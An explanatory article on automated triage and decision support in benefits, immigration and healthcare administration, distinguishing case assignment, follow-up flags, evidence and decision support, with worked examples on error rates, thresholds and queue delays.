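# Automated triage and decision support: how the human role changes when a system sorts cases, flags them or advises on them

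## How a decision is divided between a system and people

In automated triage, software sorts cases into classes that determine who handles a case, how soon, how closely, or whether anyone investigates the person behind it. In decision support, software gives a score, a summary or a recommendation to the person who is deciding. Public agencies, hospitals and employers use both, often because they have more cases than their staff can read. Both can change what happens to the person concerned, even though a caseworker takes the final decision. A caseworker here means the official or professional who handles the case, such as a benefits examiner, a visa officer or a nurse.

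### One application, from arrival to appeal

A system can play a part at many stages of a disability benefits claim in the United States. The Social Security Administration, the federal agency that pays these benefits, receives about 2.2 million claims a year. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), by a task force of benefits lawyers, disability advocates and technologists, describes the software at each stage.

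A field office reviews a new disability claim and passes it to a state agency, which makes the first decision. Early in that stage, a predictive model called Quick Disability Determinations screens the application. According to the Social Security Administration's inventory entry (2024), the model identifies claims where approval is highly likely and medical evidence is readily available, and it bases its scores on the application forms of millions of earlier claimants. Staff handle the selected claims before others, and the model does not approve or refuse any claims itself.

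A state examiner then assesses the evidence. One person's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, most of them unstructured text, and by one estimate about half of that evidence repeats reports from earlier visits. Some examiners therefore use IMAGEN, a program that analyses the language of the records and shows them the key passages, but the examiner makes the decision.

A claimant whom the examiner turns down can ask the state agency to reconsider, and then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. Staff also use software at this stage. One set of tools groups the waiting cases so that staff can specialise. Another program, Insight, checks a judge's draft ruling against the agency's regulations and flags weaknesses and inconsistencies. The Appeals Council, which reviews the judges' decisions, also uses Insight to find possible faults in them.

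According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model since May 2022 to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An official then looks at each flagged request. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that this was still the department's only deployed machine learning model in October 2025, with four more in development and testing.

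### Output, decision and outcome

Outputs, decisions and outcomes are easy to confuse. An output is what the system produces about a case, such as an approval score, a rearranged medical file or a list of faults in a draft. The decision is the act by which the agency grants or refuses the claim. The outcome is what finally happens to the claimant, such as whether a benefit is paid, and when.

A system's output can change the outcome of a case without changing the decision. For example, if an examiner approves two US disability claimants who both qualify, but a model picked only one of them for fast handling, the other may wait months longer for the same decision. People who qualify by definition have trouble earning a living in the meantime. According to the National Academy of Social Insurance, the wait for a first decision on a disability claim grew from 110 days in 2017 to 231 days in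 August 2024.

The delay may also affect some claimants more than others. Some bring very little medical evidence because they have no insurance, live far from a clinic or have been homeless. A model that looks for readily available evidence will presumably pass over most of them, however disabled they are. They would then wait longer, even if the examiner later treated them fairly.

### Rules, scores and thresholds

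The software in these examples is either rule-based or statistical. *Explaining algorithms and automation* (Binns, 2019), a guide for lawyers, illustrates both. A rule-based system applies conditions that somebody wrote down. For example, it might mark a person as eligible for settled status if they have lived in the country for more than five years. A statistical system instead compares a new case with past cases and returns a score, such as how closely a benefit application resembles earlier fraudulent ones.

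A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the value above which the agency treats a case differently. Any threshold produces two kinds of error: false positives, in which the system flags a person when the thing it looks for is absent, and false negatives, in which it misses a person when that thing is present.

Binns illustrates this with 38 people, of whom 24 go on to reoffend and 14 do not. The model wrongly flags 3 of the 14, a false positive rate of 21%, and misses 6 of the 24, a false negative rate of 25%. Of the 21 people it flags, 18 reoffend. That high proportion depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the whole group who reoffend, which here is 63%. If a model with the same error rates screened 1,000 benefit claims, of which 20 were fraudulent, it would flag about 225 claims, and only 15 of those would be fraudulent.

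| | 38 people, 24 reoffend | 1,000 claims, 20 fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 63% | 2% |
| Correct flags | 18 | 15 |
| Missed cases | 6 | 5 |
| False flags | 3 | 210 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 86% | 7% |

The caseworker who opens the second pile finds fourteen honest claimants for every fraudulent one, although the model has not changed. Knowing that a system "catches 75% of fraud" is therefore little help in deciding how to regard a flagged person, unless the base rate is also known.

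Agencies track how often their checks find a problem. Under Targeted Case Review, a British programme, officials review existing Universal Credit claims. The National Audit Office reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, compared with the 24% the department had expected.

Raising the threshold flags fewer honest people but lets more fraud through. Unless the model separates the two groups perfectly, whoever sets the threshold is choosing which mistake to make more often. In medicine, the corresponding mistakes are called undertriage and overtriage. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* defines the first as underestimating how urgent a patient's condition is, which may let it worsen, and the second as giving care to people with lesser needs, which uses up scarce resources and can expose them to harmful tests or treatment.

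A score may also measure something other than what it is meant to. The US disability model predicts approval, which reflects the agency's past decisions rather than disability itself. Binns similarly points out that models meant to predict reoffending are usually trained on arrests, and so predict rearrest. If the police stop one group more often for the same conduct, that group's scores rise, and the error rates will not reveal the problem because developers also use arrest records to count errors.

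### Where triage comes from

The word "triage" comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and originally described the sorting of farm produce. Historians usually trace the medical practice to Dominique-Jean Larrey, chief surgeon of Napoleon's army, who wrote in his memoir of the 1812 Russian campaign that the dangerously wounded should be treated first "without regard to rank or distinction". Larrey never used "triage" as a technical term. *Dominique-Jean Larrey i geneza triage'u* (Strządała, 2026), which examines all four volumes of his memoirs, concludes that they describe the practice but that medicine adopted the word later. Military surgeons first used it widely in the First World War. *Triage in Medicine, Part I* (Iserson and Moskop, 2007) dates the first systematic description of triage in civilian emergency departments to 1964.

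A triage scheme always serves some aim, which need not be the good of the person in the queue. Severity was never the only principle for sorting patients. In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson proposed deferring both the lightly wounded and those who would probably die anyway. Under a First World War manual, one urgent case that would take a long time might have to wait while a dozen quicker ones received care. In 1943, when the first penicillin reached North Africa, US military doctors gave it to soldiers with gonorrhoea, who could soon fight again, ahead of soldiers with infected wounds.

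Iserson and Moskop set three conditions for triage in the strict sense: resources are at least modestly scarce; a health worker assesses each patient, usually in a brief examination; and that worker follows an established plan rather than making ad hoc choices. *Emergency department triage* (Aacharya, Gastmans and Denier, 2011) describes the encounter in a present-day emergency department as taking two to four minutes. Under the Manchester system, the nurse uses flow charts to check for things such as pain, bleeding and consciousness, without assuming a diagnosis, and assigns one of five colours. Red means that a clinician should see the patient at once, and blue means within four hours. If the patient gets worse, staff repeat the triage.

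People also make mistakes in triage. Aacharya and colleagues cite a 1994 study of 106 patients whom an emergency department turned away under its triage guidelines. Thirty-five had good reason to come, and four of them needed admission to hospital.

The word "triage" lost some of its hospital meaning when administrations borrowed it. In political science, *Bureaucratic Overload and Organizational Policy Triage* (Knill, Steinebach and Zink, 2025) defines policy triage as an overloaded organisation favouring the tasks of some policies over others, perhaps because they are simpler or more politically visible. Automated triage is closer to hospital triage because it sorts people. But the software works from forms and records, so no one has to have met the applicant. The class it assigns may reflect the complexity of a file or the risk the agency sees in a person, whereas the colour a nurse assigns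 reflects the patient's need. A claimant whose circumstances change while the file waits may not be reassessed the way a waiting patient is.

The outcome for people ranked lowest can also differ between settings. In routine emergency triage, the department can eventually treat every patient, but public housing or school support may run out. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, formally analyze the consequences. Under a strict ranking, the agency serves each category in full, starting with the highest, until it reaches one it can serve only in part, and everyone below that category gets nothing. If there are 40 places for 100 people in ranked categories of 20, 30 and 50, everyone in the first category gets a place, people in the second have a two-in-three chance, and the other 50 have none.

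An alternative to strict ranking is to give each category a fixed share of the places. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the chances of getting a place become 100%, 40% and 16%, so no category is shut out. But if tighter funding leaves only 25 places, strict ranking still serves everyone in the neediest category, while fixed shares serve fewer than two thirds of them. These figures are calculated from stylised schemes, not measured at any agency, but strict ranking would leave the same people with nothing even if the scores were unbiased and perfectly accurate.

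### "A human makes the final decision"

The usual classification divides these arrangements in two. A solely automated decision is made without meaningful human involvement and has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. EU data protection law requires special safeguards for such decisions. Any other decision involving both a system and a person is semi-automated.

The second class is very wide. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, objects that it groups assigning a file to a caseworker with flagging an applicant as a potential security threat. Her opening example is a tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. The level determined how much scrutiny an official gave the application. When campaigners challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only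 used to allocate applications, not to decide them".

That may well have been accurate, but it did not answer the complaint. Palmiotto notes that applications from certain nationalities took longer and were more likely to be refused. This alone does not prove that the tool caused the refusals, since the applications may have differed in other ways. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could examine the matter. But if officials scrutinise one group of applications more closely, they will find more reasons to refuse them, and each refusal will carry an official's name. More generally, Binns describes how an early automated step can settle which official judges a case and what kind of judgement it receives, even though a person is involved in every decision.

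The person may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system even when other information shows that it is wrong. Binns warns of the opposite habit too, ignoring sound outputs. The formal description of a procedure doesn't show either habit, because an examiner makes the final decision whether they read all 1,000 pages of a medical file or only the passages that IMAGEN brings up.

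Figures about human decisions can be just as uninformative. In a letter to members of Parliament, Schofield, the DWP's most senior official, put the direct savings from the Universal Credit advances model at less than £5 million over three years, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* The letter attributed the savings to around 7,000 high-risk requests that agents rejected. These rejections show that agents acted on the flags. Measuring the agents' contribution would also require the number of flagged requests they approved and an estimate of how many of the 7,000 they would have rejected without a flag.

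Human involvement in a decision is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority, competence and information to change the result, so a signature alone is not enough. A caseworker can meet this standard when granting or refusing an application but lack the authority, competence and information to change how the system sorted it earlier.

### What it means to be accountable

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or a whole agency, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This sense is narrower than the common use of the word for good government in general, and it can be checked against the facts.

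Scholars have disputed the last element, the possibility of consequences. Bovens keeps it because it separates being held to account from merely providing information, even if nobody ever imposes the consequences. He avoids the word "sanction" so as not to exclude bodies such as ombudsmen, many of whom cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. The consequences may also come from another body. Auditors can usually only expose problems and recommend changes, so parliament has to apply the pressure. That pressure has limits, as British auditors have qualified their opinion on the DWP's accounts for 37 years in a row, mainly over fraud and error.

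The US agency publishes a list of its systems on a page called *Super intelligence at Social Security*, its name for artificial intelligence. A claimant can learn from such a list that a screening model exists, but this openness alone doesn't oblige anyone to justify how the model treated that claimant. Schofield's letter comes closer to requiring a justification, because Parliament can question the official who sent it.

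If an examiner refuses a disability claim, the claimant can appeal to a judge and then to the Appeals Council. Both review whether the claimant qualifies and have no obvious reason to ask why a model left the claim out of the fast queue, so the person who chose the threshold may never have to explain it. Judges' decisions can also escape scrutiny. For many years some of the agency's judges granted 10% of claims and others 90%, and federal personnel law limits how far the agency may review their decisions.

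## What separates triage from decision support

How far a caseworker can correct a system's mistake depends on how the output has already affected the case by the time they see it. Binns and Veale (2021) distinguish triage from decision support on this basis in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, which sets out five complications in applying EU data protection law to multi-stage processes. In their definition of triage, as quoted by Palmiotto, software profiles and categorises each new case, which determines "the future decision pathway that the case continues along". In decision support, also quoted by Palmiotto, the person deciding receives the output as "one source of information amongst others under consideration".

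An employer who scores job candidates but does not use the scores to filter applications is using decision support. If the employer let its recruiters read only the fifty applications with the highest scores, the same software would be doing triage. Recruiters who distrust the scores can ignore them in the first case, but in the second they can do nothing for candidates whose applications they never see.

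A rough test is whether the output would still affect the case if the person deciding never saw it. A score meant as decision support would have no effect, but a triage category would, because it has already determined who handles the case or whether anyone investigates it.

Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing Binns and Veale's article for Jotwell in 2022, highlights how earlier automated steps alter the "choice architecture" of the person who decides last, meaning which options they have and how those options appear. Binns makes a similar point about administrative law, where earlier automation may fetter later discretion. Officials fetter their discretion when they follow a fixed policy although the law requires them to consider the individual case. For example, an official who is allowed to excuse a missing document cannot do so if an automated step has sent the applicant's file elsewhere.

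### Three questions about a process

Palmiotto expanded the contrast into a fuller classification while studying migration and asylum in Europe. She used examples that Derya Ozkul had spent a year collecting through questionnaires to parliaments, interviews with officials and freedom of information requests. People still took part in most of the decisions Ozkul found, so the label "semi-automated" fitted nearly all of them. Palmiotto proposes three questions to distinguish the arrangements.

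An outcome counts as a decision only if it has legal or similarly significant effects on somebody. This excludes ordinary digitisation, such as replacing a paper tax form with an online one. *Automated decision-making and good administration* (Roehl, 2023), a study of Danish public authorities, uses a narrower definition, in which an administrative decision is legally binding and determines what is lawful in a specific case for a specific person or firm. Granting childcare benefit and refusing permission to build a house both fit this definition. Opening an investigation may be unpleasant for the person involved, but it does not obviously fit, because it settles nothing about their rights.

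The answer to *What is the role of the human in relation to the outcome?* shows whether a decision is solely automated. All the solely automated decisions in Palmiotto's material were favourable. In Norway, for instance, software grants some applications for family immigration and citizenship, and caseworkers assess the rest. If a person is meaningfully involved, Palmiotto moves on to the last question.

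Two officials may be equally free to grant or refuse an application and still have quite different roles in relation to the software's output. One may simply receive a file, while another may have to start an inquiry or may rely on the output to prove a fact.

Ferrari Zumbini (2026) argues that administrative law can no longer rely on its traditional division between acts that the law dictates and acts that leave officials discretion, and proposes three classes: human, automated and hybrid decisions. These classes establish whether a person took part, but they don't separate an official who receives a file from one who investigates an applicant. Both would be in the hybrid class, which is the grouping that Palmiotto set out to break up.

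### Triage, suspicion and evidence

Palmiotto bases her categories on the answers to the last question. Her clearest example of triage is the scheme under which European residents applied to stay in Britain after Brexit, which had received more than 7.2 million applications by the end of March 2023. Software categorised the applications and assigned them to caseworkers, sending the more complex ones to more senior staff. The caseworkers made the decisions.

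Her second category is "automated suspicion", in which the classification marks someone out for further inquiry. Under EU rules on airline passenger records, for example, software analyses travellers' data to pick out people for the authorities to examine further for links to terrorism or serious crime. An EU-funded project called iBorderCtrl would have filmed travellers answering questions, scored their facial expressions for signs of lying and sent those with high scores for more checks. There is no evidence that this method of detecting lies works. Travellers with high scores would have had to go through the extra checks even if they were then cleared.

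Software can also supply proof, which Palmiotto calls "automated evidence". Two sisters, Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, obtained refugee status in Canada as Somalis. Two years later Canada's asylum tribunal, the Refugee Protection Division, withdrew that status after concluding that they were Kenyans who had entered the country on study permits under other identities. Its main evidence was a photo comparison made with facial recognition software. The sisters challenged the comparison, citing research that such software is more likely to misidentify Black women.

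When a system's output serves as evidence, legal scholars often classify it as decision support, since officials weigh it with other material. Palmiotto treats it as a separate category because the law already has rules about evidence. The person concerned has a right to see and answer it, and the authorities must have obtained it lawfully. Germany's Federal Administrative Court, for example, annulled a refusal of asylum because it rested on phone data that officials had collected illegally. People can use these rights whether or not the decision counts as automated.

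Decision support is a broader term than triage. The IMAGEN program helps US disability examiners find passages in a medical file, but the evidence of disability is the doctors' records. German asylum officials, by contrast, use dialect software that might rate a recording as 60% Levantine Arabic and 20% Gulf Arabic. The result goes into the applicant's file and can count for or against their account of where they come from, so it is both decision support and evidence.

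Palmiotto is inconsistent about how triage differs from suspicion. In her main discussion, triage organises an authority's internal work, and suspicion is a separate category. In her closing overview, she still counts suspicion separately but describes triage as covering both the assignment of cases and follow-up action. She also lists the British Home Office's tool for detecting sham marriages as triage there, although it was her leading example of suspicion earlier.

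Automated triage here covers two forms, case assignment and follow-up flags. Case assignment determines who handles a case, in what order or with how much scrutiny. A follow-up flag, which Palmiotto calls automated suspicion, singles out a person for checks or investigation. Both count as triage because the category the system assigns fixes the next step before anyone decides the case. In case assignment, that step is distributing work among staff, while after a follow-up flag, staff find out more about the person.

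The two forms overlap when a case gets more scrutiny than usual, which Palmiotto counts as follow-up. One workable way to separate them is to ask whether anyone seeks information outside the file. A senior caseworker who reads an application more slowly is still working on an assigned case. If the category leads that caseworker to demand bank statements or call the applicant to an interview, it has become a follow-up flag. The Home Office's tool for sorting visa applicants by risk was a borderline case.

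### One score, four uses

A benefits agency might use a model that scores every claim from 0 to 100 by how closely it resembles past claims that proved to be wrong. One applicant is honest but has moved three times in a year, and her claim scores 80. Another has hidden part of his income, and his claim scores 15. The model is wrong about both, and the consequences depend on which of four rules the agency attaches to the score.

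| Rule | Honest applicant, score 80 | Applicant hiding income, score 15 | What the caseworker can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case assignment: claims above 70 go to a senior examiner | Waits until one of the few senior examiners is free | Goes to a junior examiner, who may miss the hidden income | The decision, but not the wait before it |
| Follow-up flag: claims above 70 go to an investigator | Has to produce bank statements and receive a home visit | Faces no investigation | The decision, but not the visit |
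| Selective automation: the system approves claims below 20 | A caseworker decides her claim | Receives the benefit without anyone reading his claim | Only claims that score 20 or more |
| Decision support: the caseworker sees the score with the file | The caseworker may discount the score or read the file more warily | The caseworker may check his income anyway or feel reassured | The weight of the score, and the decision |

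A test of the model's accuracy would give the same result in every row, because the scores are the same. The honest applicant probably fares worst under the follow-up flag, because she has to let an investigator into her home, and being paid in full afterwards cannot undo that. The man with hidden income is safest under selective automation, where no caseworker has a chance to catch him. Palmiotto's second question is enough to classify his claim there, because nobody takes part in approving it.

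Decision support gives the caseworker the most control over the effect of the score, but it also exposes the decision directly to automation bias. Case assignment may also introduce this bias. If senior examiners know that their pile contains only claims scoring above 70, receiving a file gives them much of the information in the score. An agency that wants assignment to route claims without influencing decisions would have to mix other claims into that pile or withhold the reason for the assignment from the examiner.

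The agency can change how it uses a risk score without changing the model. It might first show the score to caseworkers and, once they are used to it, let the same score trigger home visits. An outsider who knows only that the agency "uses risk scoring" cannot tell which of these it does. To judge how the score is used, they would need to know the threshold and what staff must do when a claim crosses it.

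### Who holds authority over the decision

Ulrik Roehl, who researches digital government in Denmark, classifies arrangements by how caseworkers and software share authority over a decision. He describes six ideal types, deliberately simplified models with which one can compare real arrangements. Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, spell out most of the steps between the two ends:

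1. Minimal automation: caseworkers do almost everything themselves.
2. Data presentation: software gathers information and displays it.
3. Suggested procedural steps: software proposes what to do next in a case.
4. Suggested decisions: software proposes how to decide it.
5. Fully automated decisions: software decides, and no caseworker takes part.
6. Autonomous decisions: software also decides, but with unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data without labelled examples to copy.

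Real arrangements often combine several types. Roehl and Crompvoets studied four areas of Danish administration. In illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation, software decides 70–80% of cases alone. When a case calls for judgement or essential data are missing, the software suggests steps to a caseworker, who carries them out and returns the case to the software. In the fourth area, return to work after long illness, caseworkers handle all of the roughly 120,000 decisions a year with the help of suggested steps, and often talk to the person to assess whether they can go back to work.

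Some of the imaginary agency's four rules fit this scale better than others. Selective automation is full automation for the claims that score below 20. Decision support counts as data presentation if the caseworker sees only a score, and as a suggested decision if the screen also recommends refusal. A follow-up flag resembles a suggested or compulsory procedural step. Case assignment barely fits the scale, because the software's authority is limited to choosing who decides.

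So software can be low on the scale and still have a lot of influence. The photo comparison in the Canadian case only presented data, yet two women lost their refugee status largely because of it. The scale is more useful for following one system over time. If an agency's software first displays records, then recommends decisions and finally makes them, it has moved up three steps, and Roehl's types would show each move. They would not show a change in what the output is used for, such as the imaginary agency starting to make home visits to people with high scores. Palmiotto's last question would reveal that change.

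### Cases that fit more than one description

ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who don't need a visa, uses one automated check to approve some applications, send the rest to officials and inform those officials' decisions. As Palmiotto describes the rules, software compares each application with police and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If it finds no match, it issues the authorisation. Otherwise, the application goes to officials in the responsible member state, who look into the match and weigh it in their decision.

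ETIAS does not fit a single label and does not need to, because Palmiotto applies her categories to outputs and says that they are not watertight, so one system can fall under several. A description should therefore cover each use separately. If a public register allowed only one label per system, it would probably record ETIAS as automated approval, and an applicant with a match could not learn from that label what happens next.

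A flag's role can also change over time. The Home Office's risk rating of a marriage is at first a reason to ask questions. The rating stays available to the official who later considers an application for permanent residence, and it forms part of that decision as something close to evidence.

Those two jobs require very different degrees of reliability. In the earlier example of 1,000 benefit claims, only 7% of the flags were correct. The flags still help an investigator who has time for only some of the claims, because fraud is more than three times as common among flagged claims as among all claims. But a flag is almost useless as proof of fraud. If it stays on file without the result of the investigation, a later caseworker may mistake it for a finding.

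A Dutch court treated such record-keeping as important in itself in a case about SyRI, a system for detecting possible welfare fraud that produced risk reports on individuals. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court held that submitting a risk report had no legal effect on the person but did affect them significantly. The court considered both that effect and the report's inclusion in risk registers when assessing whether the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life. It could reach that view without settling whether SyRI made automated decisions.

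Advice about whether to investigate is harder to classify, because its label depends on which decision is meant. Suppose software recommends a home visit in a benefit case, and an officer decides whether to make one. The recommendation is both decision support for the decision to visit and a follow-up flag for the decision on the benefit.

This is an example of what Binns and Veale call the problem of "locating decisions". Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, illustrate it with a chain in which software analyses data to produce a score or ranking, and a person uses that result to decide. They see no reason in the wording of EU data protection law to assume that only the last step counts as a decision. They would also count recommendations and other measures that lead to a particular result for someone. Whether or not the law accepts that proposal,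 anyone describing an arrangement can avoid the confusion by naming the decision before saying what the software contributes to it.

Palmiotto remarks that officers have discretion over whether to act on a suspicion "at least formally", but how free they are in practice is a question of fact. If they visit 98 of every 100 people the software recommends and almost nobody else, the recommendation works as a trigger, even if the manual calls it something else. If they turn down 40 of the 100 after reading the files and choose other people to visit without a recommendation, it works much more like advice. An agency could use its records to count the recommendations officers turned down and the visits they made without one. These counts would show whether officers ever depart from the software, but not who was right, since good recommendations also lead to high agreement.

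The definition of decision support also has a weak point, the phrase "one source of information amongst others". *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) reports a broad consensus that a statistical output does not in itself breach due process if it is only part of a decision that a person ultimately makes. But that part may be a minor detail or nearly the whole basis for the decision. The sources may also overlap. If a claim scores 80 largely because a bank statement is missing, a caseworker who sees both the score and the gap in the file may count the same fact twice, because the score alone doesn't show what caused it. Davis and Schwemer give the example of an imaginary program that finds similar past cases for a benefits official. The official cannot weigh the cases the program leaves out, so a decision support tool may also do some triage of the evidence.

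### The objection to the word "triage"

The word "triage" may mislead because it suggests that being picked out is good for the person, which is seldom true when the reason is suspicion. Palmiotto objects that authorities describe systems as "triaging" applications when the purpose is to find people to investigate, and that this diverts attention from what the systems do. The Home Office's marriage tool is a clear example. Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness* calls it the "Triage Tool", though it picks out couples for officials to investigate. The tool sorts couples into red and green, like a hospital scheme, but a red rating leads to an investigation rather than immediate attention from a clinician.

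Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further and calls risk profiling a "smokescreen" for structural discrimination and inequality. On that view, a new name would not be enough, because the problem is the practice of profiling people by risk. Since this is a claim about what such systems do, it has to be tested against evidence of how particular systems treat particular groups. Palmiotto's complaint is about vocabulary, so it holds even for a system that treats every group alike.

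The word "suspicion" also has a legal advantage, because courts are used to asking whether a suspicion is reasonable and whether it rests on facts about the individual. A lawyer who accepts the word "triage" may never think to raise these questions. Palmiotto points out that the EU's Court of Justice asked them about the automated screening of air passengers, without first deciding whether the screening was fully or partly automated.

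The wider term, "triage", is still worth keeping. If "suspicion" covered only systems that trigger an investigation, it would exclude the Home Office's visa tool, which both rated people by risk and assigned cases. It would also be the wrong word for harmless follow-up, such as a clinic inviting patients for a check because a model rates their risk of diabetes as high. In all these arrangements, a category determines the next step, and "triage" describes this without implying a motive.

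The objection is valid when "triage" is the only word used to describe what a particular system does. "The tool selects couples for investigation" is about as short as "the tool triages marriage applications" and includes what a couple would most want to know. Public Law Project, a British legal charity, pursued freedom of information requests from 2020 to 2022 to try to learn how the marriage tool worked.

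## Assigning cases to people and queues

Before anyone considers whether to grant an application, the agency must decide who will read it, when, and for how long. David Neal, then Britain's chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined these decisions at two Home Office centres, in Croydon and Liverpool, in *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023). His inspection covered the successor to the visa streaming tool that the Home Office withdrew in 2020.

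### From the form to a desk

An application for a visit visa went through five steps:

1. An official called an uploader copied the application into the casework system and typed some details, such as the applicant's income in pounds, into a routing tool.
2. The tool labelled the application "complex" or "non-complex".
3. An allocator gave non-complex applications to administrative officers and complex ones to executive officers, who are one grade higher.
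4. The application joined the queue for that grade. When the inspectors visited, Croydon was deciding non-complex applications on the fourth day and complex ones on the ninth. Liverpool was deciding them on the sixth and the fifteenth.
5. An officer made the decision. Administrative officers had a target of 40 to 50 applications a day and executive officers 25, so a complex application got roughly twice as much of an officer's time.

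The label in the second step came from a few facts on the form. In the first version, from August 2020, staff applied four criteria by hand. They checked whether the applicant had recently travelled to Britain or Ireland or lived in one of many European countries, whether the trip would cost no more than a tenth of their annual income, whether they or their sponsor had been in work for two years, and whether they meant to stay for less than a month. Staff labelled an application non-complex if it met three of the four. Later versions automated part of the check and added profiles, which are combinations of characteristics that send an application straight to the complex queue.

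The label's accuracy depended on what uploaders typed in. They had targets of 50 applications a day in Liverpool and 70 in Croydon, and one told the inspectors that they were "just looking for trigger words". Officers later in the process complained of a growing number of routing errors, which they blamed on mistakes in the manual entries.

The EU Settlement Scheme, Britain's post-Brexit scheme for European residents, also sent harder cases to more senior staff. Palmiotto, citing Ozkul's research, reports that the software matched applications to caseworkers according to their "skills, profile, and experience". A senior caseworker can be good for the applicant. Someone who has lived in Britain for years but has few documents to prove it would probably prefer an experienced official, even if it meant a longer wait. Applicants are most at risk when their difficulty doesn't show on the form,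 because their case then goes to a junior official who may not recognise it.

In the Netherlands, software helps determine which lawyer works on an appeal. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security has also been evaluating whether text mining, which extracts patterns from documents, could sort appeals, including asylum appeals. The lawyers may differ in what they know rather than in rank, so a wrong match might give an appeal to someone unfamiliar with that area of law without delaying it.

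### What a place in the queue is worth

Simple arithmetic shows how much an "urgent" label can matter. Suppose one officer can decide 10 cases a day and 9 arrive, on average. The officer has time to spare overall, but a queue still forms because cases sometimes arrive in bunches and some take much longer than others. In the standard model, arrivals are independent of each other and handling times vary randomly around an average, here a tenth of a day.

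The officer is busy 90% of the time, and when they are, the current case needs another 0.1 days on average. A new case therefore waits an average of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 days for the officer to finish the current case, plus the time taken by the cases ahead of it in the queue. If the officer takes cases in order of arrival, the total wait averages 0.09 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.9 days.

Now suppose that software marks a fifth of the cases urgent, and the officer always takes those first. Urgent cases fill 18% of the officer's time, and they wait only for each other and for the case already on the desk. Their average wait falls to 0.09 ÷ (1 − 0.18), or about 0.11 days. The other cases wait for everything already in the queue and for any urgent cases that arrive while they wait. Their average wait is 0.09 ÷ [(1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.9)], or about 1.10 days.

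| Average wait in days | In order of arrival | Urgent cases first |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases (one in five) | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Other cases (four in five) | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| All cases | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The overall average wait stays the same because the officer works no faster. Each urgent case waits 0.79 days less, and the four ordinary cases that go with it each wait about 0.20 days longer.

If the software wrongly labels an urgent case as ordinary, that case waits 1.10 days instead of 0.11, ten times as long as it should. The added delay grows as more cases arrive. If 9.5 cases arrive each day instead of 9, the wait for urgent cases barely changes, at 0.12 days, but other cases wait 2.35 days, so a mislabeled urgent case waits about twenty times as long as it should. Agencies with the worst backlogs have the most reason to sort their cases, but sorting mistakes also cause the longest delays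 there.

Realistic error rates remove much of the benefit. The model in Binns's reoffending example missed a quarter of the people it was meant to identify and wrongly flagged 3 in 14 of the rest. If a model with those error rates picked out the urgent cases at the original load of 9 a day, the urgent cases it caught would wait 0.13 days and those it missed would wait 1.27. The average wait for all urgent cases would be 0.41 days, nearly four times the wait with perfect labels.

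The overall average wait does change if the favoured cases are quicker to handle. Suppose half of the 9 daily cases take 0.05 days on average and the other half take 0.15, which keeps the officer just as busy. Taking the quick cases first cuts the overall average wait from 1.13 days to 0.80, but raises the average for slow cases to 1.45. A manager who looks only at the overall average will see an improvement, although half the applicants are worse off.

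Something similar may have happened with visit visas. The Home Office aims to decide standard applications within 15 working days. Among those it received on 1 November 2022, it met that target for 92% of non-complex applications but only 50% of complex ones. Extra checks and a shortage of trained executive officers explain part of the gap. But Neal points out that applicants in both groups had paid the same fee and had no control over whether their case was labelled complex. In its assessments of the system's effect on equality, the Home Office nevertheless predicted a "minimal" impact on service standards, which the inspectors thought unreasonable.

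### Would officials put a wrong assignment right?

The European Commission has argued that such errors do little damage. In a presentation on the EU's AI Act, it classed automated case management as low risk and said that officials who received cases unsuited to their experience "would re-direct the cases manually". Palmiotto, who quotes the presentation, replies that in a hospital, for example, an urgent patient who gets a green code instead of a red one may be in serious danger.

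Her example shows that redirection can come too late. An official can redirect a case only after looking at it, and in the example above an urgent case in the ordinary queue waits 1.10 days before anyone does. Moving it to the fast queue then achieves little. Redirection works better when the official lacks the skills a case needs, provided that they open the file early, realise that it needs someone else and can easily pass it on.

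The visit visa figures allow a rough test, because administrative officers could re-route an application to an executive officer if it turned out to be complex. Of about 3,600 applications from 1 November 2022 that the tool had labelled non-complex, officers re-routed 529, or about one in seven. The Commission is therefore right that officials notice many mismatches and act on them.

Applicants whose cases were re-routed still waited longer. The Home Office took more than 15 working days to process 66% of the re-routed applications, compared with 7.5% of those that stayed non-complex. That difference overstates the effect of re-routing, since the re-routed cases were presumably harder to begin with. A fairer comparison is with the applications that the tool labelled complex from the start, 48% of which took more than 15 working days. The remaining difference of 18 percentage points is a better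 estimate of the effect of the wrong first label, although cases that look simple and turn out not to be may be unusual in other ways too.

Neal also explains why moving a case was slow. In Croydon, an allocator had to take the case off one officer's list, then deselect every administrative officer by hand in a list of more than 100 staff before giving it to an executive officer. In Liverpool, allocators received updated lists only twice a day, so a re-routed case waited until the next morning. Officers also had reason to hesitate before passing on a case, because it did not count towards their daily target and they rarely learned whether it had really been complex.

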